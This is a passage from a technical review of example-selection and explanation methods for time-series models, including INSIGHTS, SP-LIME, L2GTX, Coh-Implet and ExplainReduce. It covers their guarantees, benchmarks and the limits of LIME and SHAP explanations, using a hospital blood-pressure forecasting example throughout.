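The diagonal step moves forward in both series, and each of the other two steps repeats a reading in one of them. *A Review and Evaluation of Elastic Distance Functions for Time Series Clustering* (Holder, Middlehurst and Bagnall, 2022) uses the same rule with squared differences. The table below is for the two windows with a drop, with the first window down the side and the second across the top.

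| | 80 | 80 | 55 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 55 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 80 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 80 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 |

The bottom right entry, 0, is the distance between the complete windows. The path to it goes right along the top row, diagonally through the matching 55s to the last column, and then down.

DTW ignores differences in duration as well as timing. If the pressure falls to 55 for ten minutes in one window and for two hours in another, and is 80 the rest of the time, the DTW distance between them is 0. INSIGHTS would then treat the windows as identical when choosing which to show, although a clinician would probably consider them very different events. A common way to limit this is to match only readings that are within a few steps of each other. Holder and colleagues describe such limits, which also reduce calculation.

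DTW also violates the triangle inequality, the rule that going from x to z directly is never longer than going by way of y. An example adapted from *Time Warp Edit Distance with Stiffness Adjustment for Time Series Matching* to blood pressure uses three windows: 80, 80, 80; 80, 80, 55; and 80, 55, 55. The distance from the first to the second is 25 and from the second to the third is 0, but from the first to the third it is 50. The last two windows are therefore identical under DTW, even though one is twice as far from the flat window as the other.

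According to *Diverse Data Selection under Fairness Constraints* (2020), the farthest-first rule for choosing diverse examples finds a set whose smallest distance between any two members is at least half of the best possible, provided that distances obey the triangle inequality. This guarantee does not cover INSIGHTS, because DTW can violate the triangle inequality and because INSIGHTS restricts each choice to a short list of candidates. Eini Porat and colleagues acknowledge that their greedy selection may miss the best set and accept this in return for speed.

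How often DTW violates the rule depends on the data. *Faster Retrieval with a Two-Pass Dynamic-Time-Warping Lower Bound* (2008) reports a test on three kinds of artificial series. In random walks, where each value equals the previous one plus noise, 20% of triples violated the rule when DTW used absolute differences and 15% when it used squared differences. No triples violated it in pure noise or in a standard set of artificial shapes.

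Other distances that allow for shifts in time might work better than DTW. Holder and colleagues compared nine such distances for sorting series into groups. DTW did worse than ordinary point-by-point distance when averages represented the groups, and was not significantly better when actual series represented them. Move-split-merge, which penalizes changes in timing, did best. However, they cite earlier work in which such distances clearly improved classifiers that label a series by its nearest neighbour. INSIGHTS also relies on nearest neighbours, so those results may be more relevant. The selection procedure does not depend on DTW specifically, so a user could replace it with another distance.

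### Finding known events

To test whether INSIGHTS selects the important windows, Eini Porat and colleagues needed data in which they knew where the events were. They used 1,000 synthetic series from a simulation in *Aiming for Relevance*. Each series represents a patient over 500 time steps and combines regular waves with random noise. The simulation adds sudden events and trends at random moments. In one kind of sudden event, a drop in one signal usually causes a surge in a second signal at the next step, and in another kind, a surge in the first signal often causes a surge in the second two steps later. Trends are the rarest events, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting at each step, so about 50 would start in the whole dataset. The simulation also counts a reading as an event if it is more than two standard deviations from the average.

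The test measured coverage (the share of event types that appeared in the summary) and the share of examples that contained any event. The results are for summaries of six examples.

| Method | Event types found | Examples with an event |
|---|---|---|
| INSIGHTS with DTW | 100% | 6 of 6 |
| INSIGHTS without DTW | 75% | 6 of 6 |
| ProtoDash | 75% | 6 of 6 |
| Random selection | 25% | 1 of 6 |
| MMD-critic | 0% | 0 of 6 |

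MMD-critic, which looks for typical windows, found no events. With eight examples it found half of the event types, and changing its mix of prototypes and criticisms made little difference. ProtoDash did much better even though it doesn't measure importance, perhaps because it keeps adding whatever the existing examples represent worst.

The version of INSIGHTS without DTW uses a diversity measure that was not designed for time series. Its utility functions are the same as the full version's, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the distance measure. With six examples, INSIGHTS covered 100% of event types with DTW and 75% without it, a difference of one event type if there were four. ProtoDash reached 100% with ten examples, while INSIGHTS without DTW needed twenty. Eini Porat and colleagues attribute the gap to methods that treat a surge as different from the same surge one step later,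 and so select repeats.

A missing event type could matter a great deal to a clinician who looks at only six windows. But the test favours INSIGHTS, because its utility functions score departures from the normal range, trends and changes of trend, which are the same kinds of event that the simulation contains. Without this information, ProtoDash still missed only one type. A harder test would include events that none of the utility functions describe.

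The second test used Sleep-EDF, a collection of recordings of the brain's electrical activity during sleep. INSIGHTS found 80% of the event types, and all its examples contained an event. Its coverage stayed at 80% for every summary size tested, probably because the utility functions ranked the missing type low. Random selection was the only comparison, because ProtoDash and MMD-critic ran out of memory even with only 30% of the recordings. It found no events.

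Eini Porat and colleagues say a main limitation is the shortage of suitable data. Public datasets often label each series as a whole, for example as showing an irregular heartbeat, but few mark the moments that would be important to forecast.

### Time and memory

The sleep test ran on a server with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. Methods that compare every window with every other can run out of memory even there. Storing each pair's similarity as an eight-byte number takes 80 GB for 100,000 windows and the full 500 GB for 250,000.

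INSIGHTS avoids most of these comparisons by sorting first. If it considers 20 candidates for each of six places, it makes no comparisons for the first place, 20 for the second, 40 for the third and so on, for a total of 300. Comparing all pairs of 100,000 windows would take about 5 billion. This matters because DTW is slow. Comparing two windows of 72 readings requires filling in 5,184 table entries, and doubling the length of the windows quadruples that number. Boneh and colleagues note that no method that works for all series can be much faster unless a widely used hypothesis in complexity theory is false.

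Sorting makes the running time of INSIGHTS log-linear in the number of windows. If the number of windows grows from 100,000 to a million, INSIGHTS takes about twelve times as long, while a method that compares all pairs takes a hundred times as long. Eini Porat and colleagues measured running times and found that they rose quadratically for ProtoDash and MMD-critic but roughly linearly for INSIGHTS.

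The memory failure may be due more to the software than to ProtoDash itself. The ProtoDash formulas use each window's average similarity to the dataset, which a program can calculate one window at a time without storing the similarity of every pair. This would still take a long time, but it would not need 500 GB of memory.

*QSMP* (Mendoza-Cardenas, Silva and Brockmeier, 2026) finds representative windows in long recordings. It estimates how many similar windows surround each window, then links each one to its nearest neighbour in a denser region. Cutting the longest links divides the windows into groups, and the window in the densest part of each group represents that group. QSMP compares all pairs of windows but stores only a few numbers per window. Snippet-Finder, an earlier method for time series, needs memory that grows with the square of the recording's length, and Mendoza-Cardenas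 and colleagues could not run it on recordings with several million readings.

Eini Porat and colleagues did not compare INSIGHTS with either method. QSMP would have been a stronger baseline than random selection on the sleep data, if its running time had been acceptable. In its usual form, QSMP would be less suitable for blood pressure because it rescales every window to the same average and spread, so a fall from 80 to 75 mmHg looks the same as a fall from 80 to 55 mmHg with the same shape.

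### The stock-price study

Eini Porat and colleagues also tested whether the summaries help people understand a model. They recruited 103 STEM students, who first had to show that they could read a graph. Each participant saw six examples of a model forecasting the share prices of Microsoft, Amazon and General Electric. INSIGHTS selected the examples for 49 participants and ProtoDash for the other 54. The study had no group with random examples or no examples, so it compares the two methods but does not measure how much either helps.

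After considering how the model might work, the participants answered four questions. For each one, they saw a share price and three possible forecasts, and had to pick the forecast that came from the model they had seen. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.33. The INSIGHTS group scored 0.77 and the ProtoDash group 0.68, so the INSIGHTS group gave about one more correct answer for every three participants. Both groups clearly did better than chance, but the difference between them was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.08).

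The INSIGHTS group's advantage came from the two harder questions, on which it did 20% better. On the other two, about 80% of participants were right whichever summary they had seen. Graduate students also benefited more than undergraduates, which Eini Porat and colleagues consider encouraging because graduates are closer to the intended users. With only about 50 people per group, these finer comparisons are suggestive at best.

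The model was very simple and forecast each price from the previous one, with some added noise, much like the simplest method in the comparison of vital-sign forecasters by Hinrichs and colleagues. Such a model always lags one step behind. The lag is easy to see when the price jumps and almost impossible to see when the price is flat, so examples with large movements should make it easier to recognise. A neural network that forecasts blood pressure may behave differently during a slow decline, a sudden drop and a recovery, and six examples might not be enough to reveal the pattern.

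Participants in the INSIGHTS group rated the explanation as more complete (p = 0.03) and the task as less demanding (p = 0.04). Most of the other differences in the questionnaire were not significant. When a questionnaire has many items, one or two can fall below 0.05 by chance. If these p-values are uncorrected, neither would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for even two comparisons.

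## Summarising the explanations instead of the examples

INSIGHTS chooses windows by what the recorded series looks like, so it picks the same six windows for any two forecasters. A forecaster might predict two similar falls in blood pressure for different reasons, one because of recent pressure readings and the other because of a rising heart rate. If the two pressure traces look alike, a rule that favours diverse windows will leave one of them out. A method can catch such differences only if it explains each forecast before choosing. Several methods therefore run a local explainer on many cases first, then use the explanations to choose a few cases, patterns or simple models to show.

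### SP-LIME

SP-LIME (submodular pick LIME) appeared in the same paper as LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues assume that a user has time to read only B explanations. They argue that the choice of cases should take the explanations into account, because looking at raw data is not enough to understand a model's predictions.

SP-LIME runs LIME on every case and collects the results in a table W, with a row for each case and a column for each feature. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the size of feature j's coefficient in the explanation of case i, ignoring its sign. Each feature then gets an overall importance

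Iⱼ = √(Σ Wᵢⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the cases. The *coverage* of a chosen set V, here meaning the total importance of the features that its explanations use, is

c(V) = Σ Iⱼ · 1[Wᵢⱼ > 0 for at least one case i in V]

The term in brackets is 1 if any chosen explanation uses feature j and 0 if none does. In the following invented example, a clinician has time to look at two of four windows, and the features are channels.

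| Window | Heart rate | Blood pressure | Oxygen level | Breathing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Importance | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The blood-pressure column adds up to 16, so its importance is 4. Window A covers heart rate and blood pressure, for a total of 7. Window B covers the same two channels, so it adds nothing once A is in the set. Window C would add 1 and window D would add 2, so SP-LIME picks A and D, with a coverage of 9. But the best pair is C and D, which covers all four channels, with a coverage of 10.

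SP-LIME misses the best pair because it adds one case at a time, choosing whichever increases coverage the most. Finding the best set is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it quickly for every large dataset. This greedy search still has a guarantee because coverage is *submodular*, which means that a case never adds more coverage after other cases have been added than before. The B cases in the best set could together close the gap between the current coverage and the best possible, so at least one of them must close 1/B or more of it, and the greedy search does at least that well at every step. After B steps, the remaining gap is at most a fraction (1 − 1/B)^B of the best coverage, and this fraction is always less than 1/e. SP-LIME therefore reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best coverage, and 67% when B is six. MMD-critic has a guarantee of the same form, but under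 stricter conditions.

The guarantee's usefulness depends on how coverage is defined. Window D covers heart rate even though its coefficient there is small. Because the table omits signs, a window in which creatine kinase raises the forecast also covers every window in which it lowers it. The rule also relies on LIME setting most coefficients to zero. SHAP scores are rarely exactly zero, so a single case could cover every feature, and the rule would then have no basis for choosing the other five.

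Each column also has to mean the same thing in every row. This holds when the columns are words, but Ribeiro and colleagues point out that patches of different images are not directly comparable. Stretches of a time series have the same problem, since the sixth hour of one patient's record has no particular connection to the sixth hour of another's.

SP-LIME also needs a LIME explanation for every case, which *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, calls a major challenge.

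Ribeiro and colleagues tested the selection on simulated users, who tried to choose the better of two random forests. The two forests had almost the same accuracy on validation data, but their accuracy on test data differed by at least five percentage points. Ten artificial features predicted the class in the training and validation data but not in the test data. Simulated users distrusted any artificial feature they saw in an explanation. They picked the better forest more often with SP-LIME than with randomly chosen explanations, especially when they saw only a few explanations. However, the simulated users recognised every misleading feature they saw, which real users may not do. Experiments with people also favoured SP-LIME.

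### L2GTX

Mekonnen and colleagues developed L2GTX for models that classify single-channel time series. It makes explanations comparable by describing them as events, such as a rise or a peak. The method has five steps and starts from a random sample of 15 cases per class, or 30 for larger datasets.

The first step explains each sampled case with LOMATCE (LOcal Model-Agnostic Time-series Classification Explanations). LOMATCE works like LIME, but it perturbs random segments and uses dynamic time warping to measure how far each perturbed copy is from the original. The main difference is in what the surrogate receives as input. LOMATCE finds four types of event in every copy:

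- increases and decreases, each with a start time, a duration and an average slope
- local peaks and local dips, each with a time and a value

LOMATCE then groups similar events of each type and counts how many events from each group appear in each copy. For a heartbeat, one group might contain rises that start near step 20 and another might contain tall peaks near step 35. The surrogate predicts the classifier's output from these counts, and its coefficients show how much each group matters. A segment-based explanation only shows which parts of the series mattered to the prediction, whereas LOMATCE also describes what happened in them.

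The quality of the surrogate depends on how LOMATCE perturbs the series. In *Interpreting Black-Box Time Series Classifiers using Parameterised Event Primitives*, Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio describe an early version from 2024 and test it on 100 cases from each of two datasets. On recordings of hand movements, average fidelity was 0.64 when they replaced segments with zeros and 0.44 when they used averages. On heartbeats, it was 0.76 with zeros and 0.67 with averages.

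In the second step, L2GTX keeps only the most important groups from each case, then merges groups of the same type across cases if their average events are close together. Raising a setting called the merge percentile leaves fewer, broader groups. The result is a table like SP-LIME's, with merged groups of events as its columns.

The third and fourth steps follow SP-LIME. L2GTX computes each merged group's importance as the square root of its column total, then greedily chooses cases that cover the most important groups. The fifth step pools the events from the chosen cases and reports the mean and standard deviation of their properties. A class summary might list a rise that starts at time step 20 ± 3 and lasts 8 ± 2 time steps, along with its share of the total importance.

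On a dataset of Robusta and Arabica coffee beans, the summaries were similar to chemists' earlier descriptions of the two varieties. Each series is a light spectrum, so position along the spectrum takes the place of time. Two classifiers both relied on positions 210 to 240, where the Robusta summary had mostly tall peaks and the Arabica summary had lower peaks and some dips.

#### The faithfulness score

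Mekonnen and colleagues tested L2GTX on six public datasets with a convolutional network (FCN) and a version with an added recurrent part (LSTM-FCN). They measured "global faithfulness" with R², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that a surrogate reproduces, where 1 is a perfect match. The table shows the scores for the least and the most merging.

| Dataset | FCN, least merging | FCN, most merging | LSTM-FCN, least merging | LSTM-FCN, most merging |
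|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG200 (heartbeats) | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| GunPoint (hand movements) | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Coffee (spectra) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| FordA (engine noise) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| FordB (engine noise) | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| CBF (artificial shapes) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The scores range from about 0.50 to 0.83. At the lower end, the surrogates miss about half of the variation in the classifier's output, even though the classifier labels almost every test series correctly. Mekonnen and colleagues focus on how little merging changes the scores, and conclude that L2GTX can compress the explanations without losing faithfulness.

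The scores don't support this conclusion, because global faithfulness does not measure the merged summary. It is an average over the set S of chosen cases:

GF(S) = (1/|S|) Σ F(xᵢ)

Here F(xᵢ) is the R² of case i's own surrogate, which LOMATCE fits in the first step. Merging comes later, so it can affect the average of these values only by changing which cases L2GTX chooses.

The choice of cases can't change much either. Mekonnen and colleagues set the number of chosen cases equal to the number sampled per class. With two classes and 15 cases from each, L2GTX picks 15 of the 30 cases, or all 15 if it runs separately for each class. Heavy merging also leaves fewer groups for the chosen cases to cover. Once every group is covered, no other case adds coverage, so the remaining picks are arbitrary. The average R² over so large a share of the sample would be stable under almost any selection rule.

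A bad merge would therefore leave global faithfulness unchanged and go unnoticed. Suppose half of the chosen heartbeats have an important rise at step 10 and the other half have one at step 50. If L2GTX merged the two groups, the summary would show a rise at step 30 ± 20, although no heartbeat has a rise at step 30.

A better test would check the summary against new cases, for example by removing the events it describes and measuring how much the classifier's output changes. Mekonnen and colleagues have also not tested L2GTX with users or on series with several channels. The method needs classes, which a model that forecasts blood pressure does not have.

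### Coh-Implet

In *Implet*, Meng, Kan and colleagues (2025) ran a removal test of this kind on their own summaries. Their method looks for *implets*, short stretches of a series with high feature attributions. A stretch qualifies if its total attribution plus a small bonus for length passes a threshold.

Coh-Implet then groups similar implets from different series. It uses dynamic time warping to compare their values and attributions together, so two stretches with the same shape end up in different groups if their attributions differ greatly. The reader sees the average of each group. For example, a classifier that separated weekends from weekdays using hourly pedestrian counts from Melbourne's Chinatown relied mainly on the hours between 1 and 6 a.m.

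Meng and colleagues tested the group averages by building them from half of each dataset and searching the other half for stretches with similar shapes. They replaced those stretches with smooth random curves and compared the drop in the classifier's accuracy with the drop from replacing random stretches of the same length. On most of the 13 datasets, accuracy fell about as much as it did when they removed implets found directly in the second half. This is stronger evidence than L2GTX's score, because it tests the averaged patterns themselves on series that weren't used to create them.

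The method did poorly on some datasets, including FordA, where Meng and colleagues say the class depends mainly on frequencies that recur throughout the series. A list of typical event times is unlikely to describe such a classifier well, yet L2GTX's faithfulness score for FordA looks similar to its scores for the other datasets. Implets also worked better with gradient-based attributions, which require access to the model's internals, than with LIME or SHAP, whose scattered scores rarely formed continuous stretches.

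### ExplainReduce

ExplainReduce, by Seppäläinen and colleagues, treats each local explanation as a small model that can make predictions for other cases too. If a linear surrogate fitted to one patient also predicts the forecaster's output for a hundred others, those hundred may not need separate explanations. ExplainReduce selects a few surrogates, called *proxies*, that together imitate the complex model.

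It first records how well every surrogate fits every case in a loss matrix:

Lᵢⱼ = ℓ(gᵢ(xⱼ), ŷⱼ)

Here gᵢ(xⱼ) is surrogate i's prediction for case j, ŷⱼ is the complex model's output, and ℓ is a loss, such as squared error, that measures the difference between them. A surrogate fits a case if the loss is at most a tolerance ε. In this small invented matrix, ε is 1, and the user wants two of the three surrogates.

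| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Model 2 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Model 3 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Model 1 fits items 1 to 3, model 2 fits items 3 and 4, and model 3 fits items 4 and 5. ExplainReduce offers three objectives for choosing among them.

*Maximum coverage* looks for the set of models that fits the largest share of items. The greedy search starts with model 1, which fits three items. It then picks model 3, which adds items 4 and 5, over model 2, which would add only item 4. Models 1 and 3 together cover every item.

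*Minimum loss* looks for the set with the lowest average loss, assuming that each item uses whichever chosen model fits it best:

ℒ(S) = (1/n) Σ min Lᵢⱼ

Models 1 and 3 have an average loss of 0.6. Models 1 and 2 have a lower average loss of 0.34, because model 2 is very accurate on items 3 and 4 and only just misses item 5. This objective therefore selects models 1 and 2, even though they cover only four of the five items.

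The *balanced* objective combines the two:

U(S) = λ · C(S) + (1 − λ) · (ℒ₀ − ℒ(S)) / ℒ₀

C(S) is the coverage, ℒ₀ is the loss of a baseline and λ sets the balance. With λ = 0.5, which Seppäläinen and colleagues recommend, and a baseline loss of 2, models 1 and 3 score 0.85 and models 1 and 2 score 0.815. Full coverage scores higher here because model 2's extra accuracy doesn't make up for the item left uncovered.

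All three objectives have the same 1 − 1/e guarantee as SP-LIME, but for minimum loss it applies to the improvement over the baseline, not the loss itself. If the baseline loss is 2 and the best possible loss is 0.4, the guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.99, more than twice the best. Seppäläinen and colleagues compared the greedy search with the true optimum on four datasets, choosing five proxies from 100 LIME explanations. Average coverage was at least 97% of the best possible. The loss on training data was 1.25 to 2.1 times the optimum, but on new data it was at most 20% higher.

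#### Five models in place of hundreds

The main experiments used twelve tabular datasets, with tasks such as predicting car prices, detecting spam and identifying subatomic particles. The complex models included random forests, neural networks and boosted trees. For each model, Seppäläinen and colleagues generated local explanations with several methods and reduced them to a few proxies. In most datasets, five proxies approximated the complex model on new data about as well as 500 local explanations did, and sometimes better. Using more than five proxies brought little further improvement.

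Five models can outperform the 500 they were chosen from. The full set predicts a new case using the nearest training case's explanation, which may fit few other cases well. ExplainReduce chooses proxies that work for many cases, so they are probably less sensitive to the quirks of any single case.

A random forest trained on one of the particle datasets had learned to tell whether sprays of particles came from quarks or gluons. ExplainReduce cut 500 explanations down to four proxies, whose coefficients agreed with physical theory. For example, wider sprays generally counted as evidence for gluons.

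On a dataset of personal incomes, a single linear model approximated the complex model better on new data than the full set of local explanations did. But it fitted only about 60% of cases within the tolerance, fewer than the proxies did. A hospital should therefore try one simple model before building a set of proxies, and check coverage as well as average loss.

ExplainReduce also matched or beat SP-LIME on fidelity and coverage, and both methods made their selections in seconds. The comparison favours ExplainReduce, which optimises these measures directly, whereas SP-LIME is designed to show the user all the important features.

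The choice of objective matters most for rare events. In the invented hospital from earlier sections, sudden drops make up 15 of 1,000 windows, so proxies could cover 98.5% of windows and miss every drop. The minimum loss objective with squared errors is less likely to miss them. If a proxy is off by 1 mmHg on each of the 950 quiet windows and by 25 mmHg on each drop, the quiet windows add 950 to the total loss and the drops add 9,375, so the search would soon add a proxy that fits the drops.

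Seppäläinen and colleagues say the main limitation is that ExplainReduce ignores where cases lie in the data. The cases that share a proxy may be scattered, so a clinician could understand all five proxies and still not know which one applies to the next patient. None of the twelve tasks was a time-series forecast. A linear proxy for a model that uses twelve hours of 140 variables in ten-minute steps could have 10,080 coefficients, too many for a simple explanation. Such a proxy would need segments or events as inputs, as in LOMATCE.

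### Comparing the two orders

| Method | Explanations needed before choosing | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| INSIGHTS | None | Real windows with the model's forecasts |
| SP-LIME | One for every case | Real cases with feature scores |
| L2GTX | 15 or 30 per class | Typical events for each class |
| Coh-Implet | One for every series it uses | Averaged shapes with attributions |
| ExplainReduce | About 500 | A few simple models and the cases each one fits |

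Explaining the examples before summarising takes longer, but sampling has narrowed the gap. At the speed assumed in the first section, explaining six windows takes 12 seconds, 500 takes about 17 minutes, and all 100,000 takes more than two days. Seventeen minutes is a short wait for a hospital that evaluates a forecaster once.

Sampling can miss rare events before any selection begins. If 10 of the 100,000 windows contain a certain kind of event, a random sample of 500 has about a 95% chance of including none of them. INSIGHTS scores every window, so it can find such events if a utility function describes them.

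A clinician can compare a real window with the patient's history and judge whether the forecast was sensible. An average event or a set of coefficients covers more cases but is harder to check because it does not belong to any particular patient.

Selecting examples by their explanations has the advantage that the model influences the choice. INSIGHTS selects from the recorded series without needing a model, and Eini Porat and colleagues suggest using it that way to search large collections of recordings. Its summaries can include successful forecasts as well as failures. But if a forecaster has two different ways of predicting a sudden drop, INSIGHTS might show only one of them.

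Explanation-based selection has the opposite weakness, in that it does not consider which cases matter to the user. If a forecasting model relies on the same channels in quiet periods as in emergencies, six quiet windows could cover every important feature. The selection also depends on how closely the explanations match the model. If a surrogate reproduces only half of the variation in the model's output, some differences between explanations may be due to surrogate errors.

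*Alike Parts* combines examples and explanations for tabular data. It chooses prototypes by their distance to the other cases, as usual, but adds a term for feature importance so that the prototypes differ in which features matter. On a diabetes dataset, age was important for at least one prototype only when this term was included. Across six datasets, predictions based on the prototypes also matched the model's slightly better (p ≈ 0.068), though this may be partly because the new version had extra settings, which were tuned for fidelity on the test data. The method needs an explanation for every case, and the computation required grows with the square of the number of cases. It has not yet been tested with users.

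A hospital could also combine the two orders. It could use INSIGHTS to shortlist the 500 windows with the highest utility, explain all of them in about 17 minutes, and then choose six whose explanations differ. The shortlist would still include the sudden drops, and the explanations could show whether the forecaster predicts them all in the same way. None of these papers tests this combination.

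## What explanations of a few selected cases can show about a model

Eini Porat and colleagues describe INSIGHTS as a practical way to select windows for local explainers, which would then run only on those windows. They do not test this use. In their three studies, they counted the events in summaries, interviewed clinicians and quizzed students, but did not run LIME, SHAP or any other local explainer on the selected windows.

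Averaged explanations can be poor, which is one reason to try a front end. In *TsSHAP*, Raykar, Jati and colleagues (2023) trained decision trees to imitate a forecaster, using features that people can understand, such as the previous value or the average of the last few. They then calculated SHAP scores for the trees. Their global explanations combine the sizes of the scores across the whole dataset. To measure faithfulness, they altered the series slightly and correlated the change in the forecast with the change in the scores' total. The table averages their results over five datasets.

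| Forecaster | Global faithfulness | Local faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Last value | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Value from the same season last year | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Moving average | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Prophet | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| XGBoost | 0.13 | 0.53 |

Local explanations did better than global ones for every forecaster except the seasonal one. The measure may put global explanations at a disadvantage, because they show how much a feature affected forecasts but not whether it raised or lowered them. Even so, Eini Porat and colleagues cite the weak global results as evidence of a problem with averaging, and suggest running TsSHAP's local explanations on the windows that INSIGHTS selects.

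Six local explanations can tell a clinician how a forecaster behaves in general only if four premises hold:

1. The explainer is accurate on the selected windows.
2. The selected windows show the forecaster's main behaviours.
3. The explanation of one window also holds for similar windows.
4. Readers do not mistake the selected windows for common ones.

### Accuracy on the selected windows

LIME and SHAP alter the input, and the altered copies can be especially unrealistic when the window is eventful, as most of the windows that INSIGHTS selects are. Replacing half an hour of readings with the average of 80 mmHg changes almost nothing if a patient's blood pressure is steady at 80, but if the pressure has fallen to 55, the replacement makes it jump to 80 and drop back within the hour. The training data may contain no such trace, so the forecaster's output could be almost anything, and the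 LIME and SHAP scores depend on that output.

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) tests four explainers, including KernelSHAP and TS-MULE, on constructed examples in which each value depends on earlier ones. Each explainer fails at least one test. In a simplified version of one example, a patient's last two readings, a and b, are always equal. One model forecasts b and another forecasts 2b − a, so they agree on every real patient. If both readings are 100 and the baseline is 80, SHAP gives a and b scores of 0 and 20 for the first model, but −20 and 40 for the second. The scores differ only because SHAP evaluates the models on combinations that never occur, such as a = 80 with b = 100.

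Explainers that use a model's internal workings can have the same problem. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up the model's sensitivity to each reading along a straight path from the baseline to the real input. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, point out that the series along this path are constructed without regard to the relationships between time steps and can be unlike any real data.

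#### Two benchmarks

Two benchmarks from 2026 rank LIME and SHAP in opposite orders. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used three neural networks per task to predict death, length of stay and a complication of diabetes from hospital records. They removed the features an explainer scored as important and, separately, the ones it scored as unimportant. With a good explanation, the predicted probability drops a lot after the first removal and hardly at all after the second. They scored each explanation by multiplying the first drop by one minus the second, so drops of 0.5 and 0.1 would give 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

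SHAP scored higher than random feature scores in all nine combinations of task and network. LIME scored lower than random feature scores in three of the nine, and lower than SHAP in seven. Integrated gradients scored higher than LIME in all nine and higher than SHAP in seven, but the method isn't model-agnostic.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, built a test with known answers. They turned the outline of each computer-generated bird into a series by recording the distance from a central point to every point along the edge, then trained a classifier to identify the type of bird from the series. To find out how much a wing mattered, they removed it from the picture, converted the new outline and measured the change in the classifier's output. The method is designed to include birds with missing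 parts in training, which keeps the altered inputs realistic.

| Explainer | Similarity to the true scores (1 is perfect) | Telling relevant steps from others (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| T-SHAP, sliding windows | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.01 | 0.50 |

RISE, which hides random stretches of the series, did best, but none of the explainers came close to the true scores. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suspect that KernelSHAP failed because it scored each time step separately, in series of up to 1,251 steps, and had little background data to fill the gaps. T-SHAP, which calculates Shapley values for longer stretches, did nearly as well as LIME on similarity, which supports their suspicion. The reversed ranking may therefore have more to do with settings than with LIME and SHAP themselves.

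Both benchmarks tested classifiers, and Fan and colleagues chose their cases at random. Neither benchmark shows how accurate an explainer would be on a forecaster's most extreme windows.

#### Stability and disagreement

Explanations can also vary for reasons unrelated to the patient. *GroupSegment-SHAP* reports an experiment in which the same sample was explained repeatedly and only the background data changed. KernelSHAP's scores changed more than those of the other five methods compared, while the paper's own method was consistently stable. *PAX-TS* (Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou, 2025) reports that TS-MULE's results vary greatly because of its randomness, but gives no figures.

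Different explainers often disagree, too. *A multi-method explainable AI for analyzing hybrid SARIMAX-GRU temperature forecasting* compares four methods on a model that forecasts temperatures in data centres. For one sensor, the feature rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and a permutation method correlated at 0.88 to 0.99 with one another, but at only 0.44 to 0.66 with LIME's. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compares two methods on a model that detects brief awakenings during sleep. The two methods agreed strongly on which channels mattered overall, but less on where in a recording some important channels, such as pulse, mattered. A front end relies on individual explanations, so agreement on the overall ranking is not enough.

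Two explainers can disagree and both be correct, as in the heart-rate example from the first section, where the explanations used different baselines. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only if both explainers use the same baseline, the same kind of perturbation and the same rule for handling missing inputs. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) make a related point about stability in *Rethinking Robustness*. If a model gives two similar inputs different outputs, their explanations may differ because of the model rather than a weakness in the explainer.

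A sudden change in the scores from one time step to the next can be a warning sign. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a measure of this drift, which equals 1 when the scores change perfectly smoothly. But scores should change when something happens to the patient, so the measure is hardest to interpret on eventful windows. Smooth scores can also be inaccurate. The method proposed in *NVExplain* (2026) gave much smoother scores than TimeSHAP on weather data, but on another dataset it was worse than integrated gradients at identifying the inputs that mattered (67% compared with 76%).

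#### More realistic changes

One way to improve accuracy is to alter the input more gently. Kreuzer and colleagues change one reading by a small percentage and its neighbours by less the further they are from it. With their settings, lowering one reading by 10% in a steady trace of 80 mmHg gives 80, 77.1, 73.8, 72, 73.8, 77.1, 80. This looks more like a real dip than a single reading of 72 would. However, they compared their method with TS-MULE and ShapTime mainly on what each can explain, and did not test which was most accurate.

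Choosing better segments may also help. *InteDisUX* (Tran, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with small equal segments and merges neighbouring ones when this improves the explanation. Its explanations were more faithful than those of LIME-based methods on 12 datasets and more robust on 8 of them. The method uses integrated gradients, so it needs access to the model's internals.

A hospital can also test each explanation on the window it describes. If hiding the two highest-scoring segments changes the forecast by 15 mmHg and hiding two random ones changes it by 4, the high-scoring segments matter to the forecast. Hiding the segments one at a time is safer, because Jang and colleagues found that common tests let opposite effects cancel out. If one segment raises the forecast by 10 and another lowers it by 9, hiding both changes it by only 1. The replacement readings should come from similar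 patients, or the test will depend on the same unrealistic inputs as the explainer.

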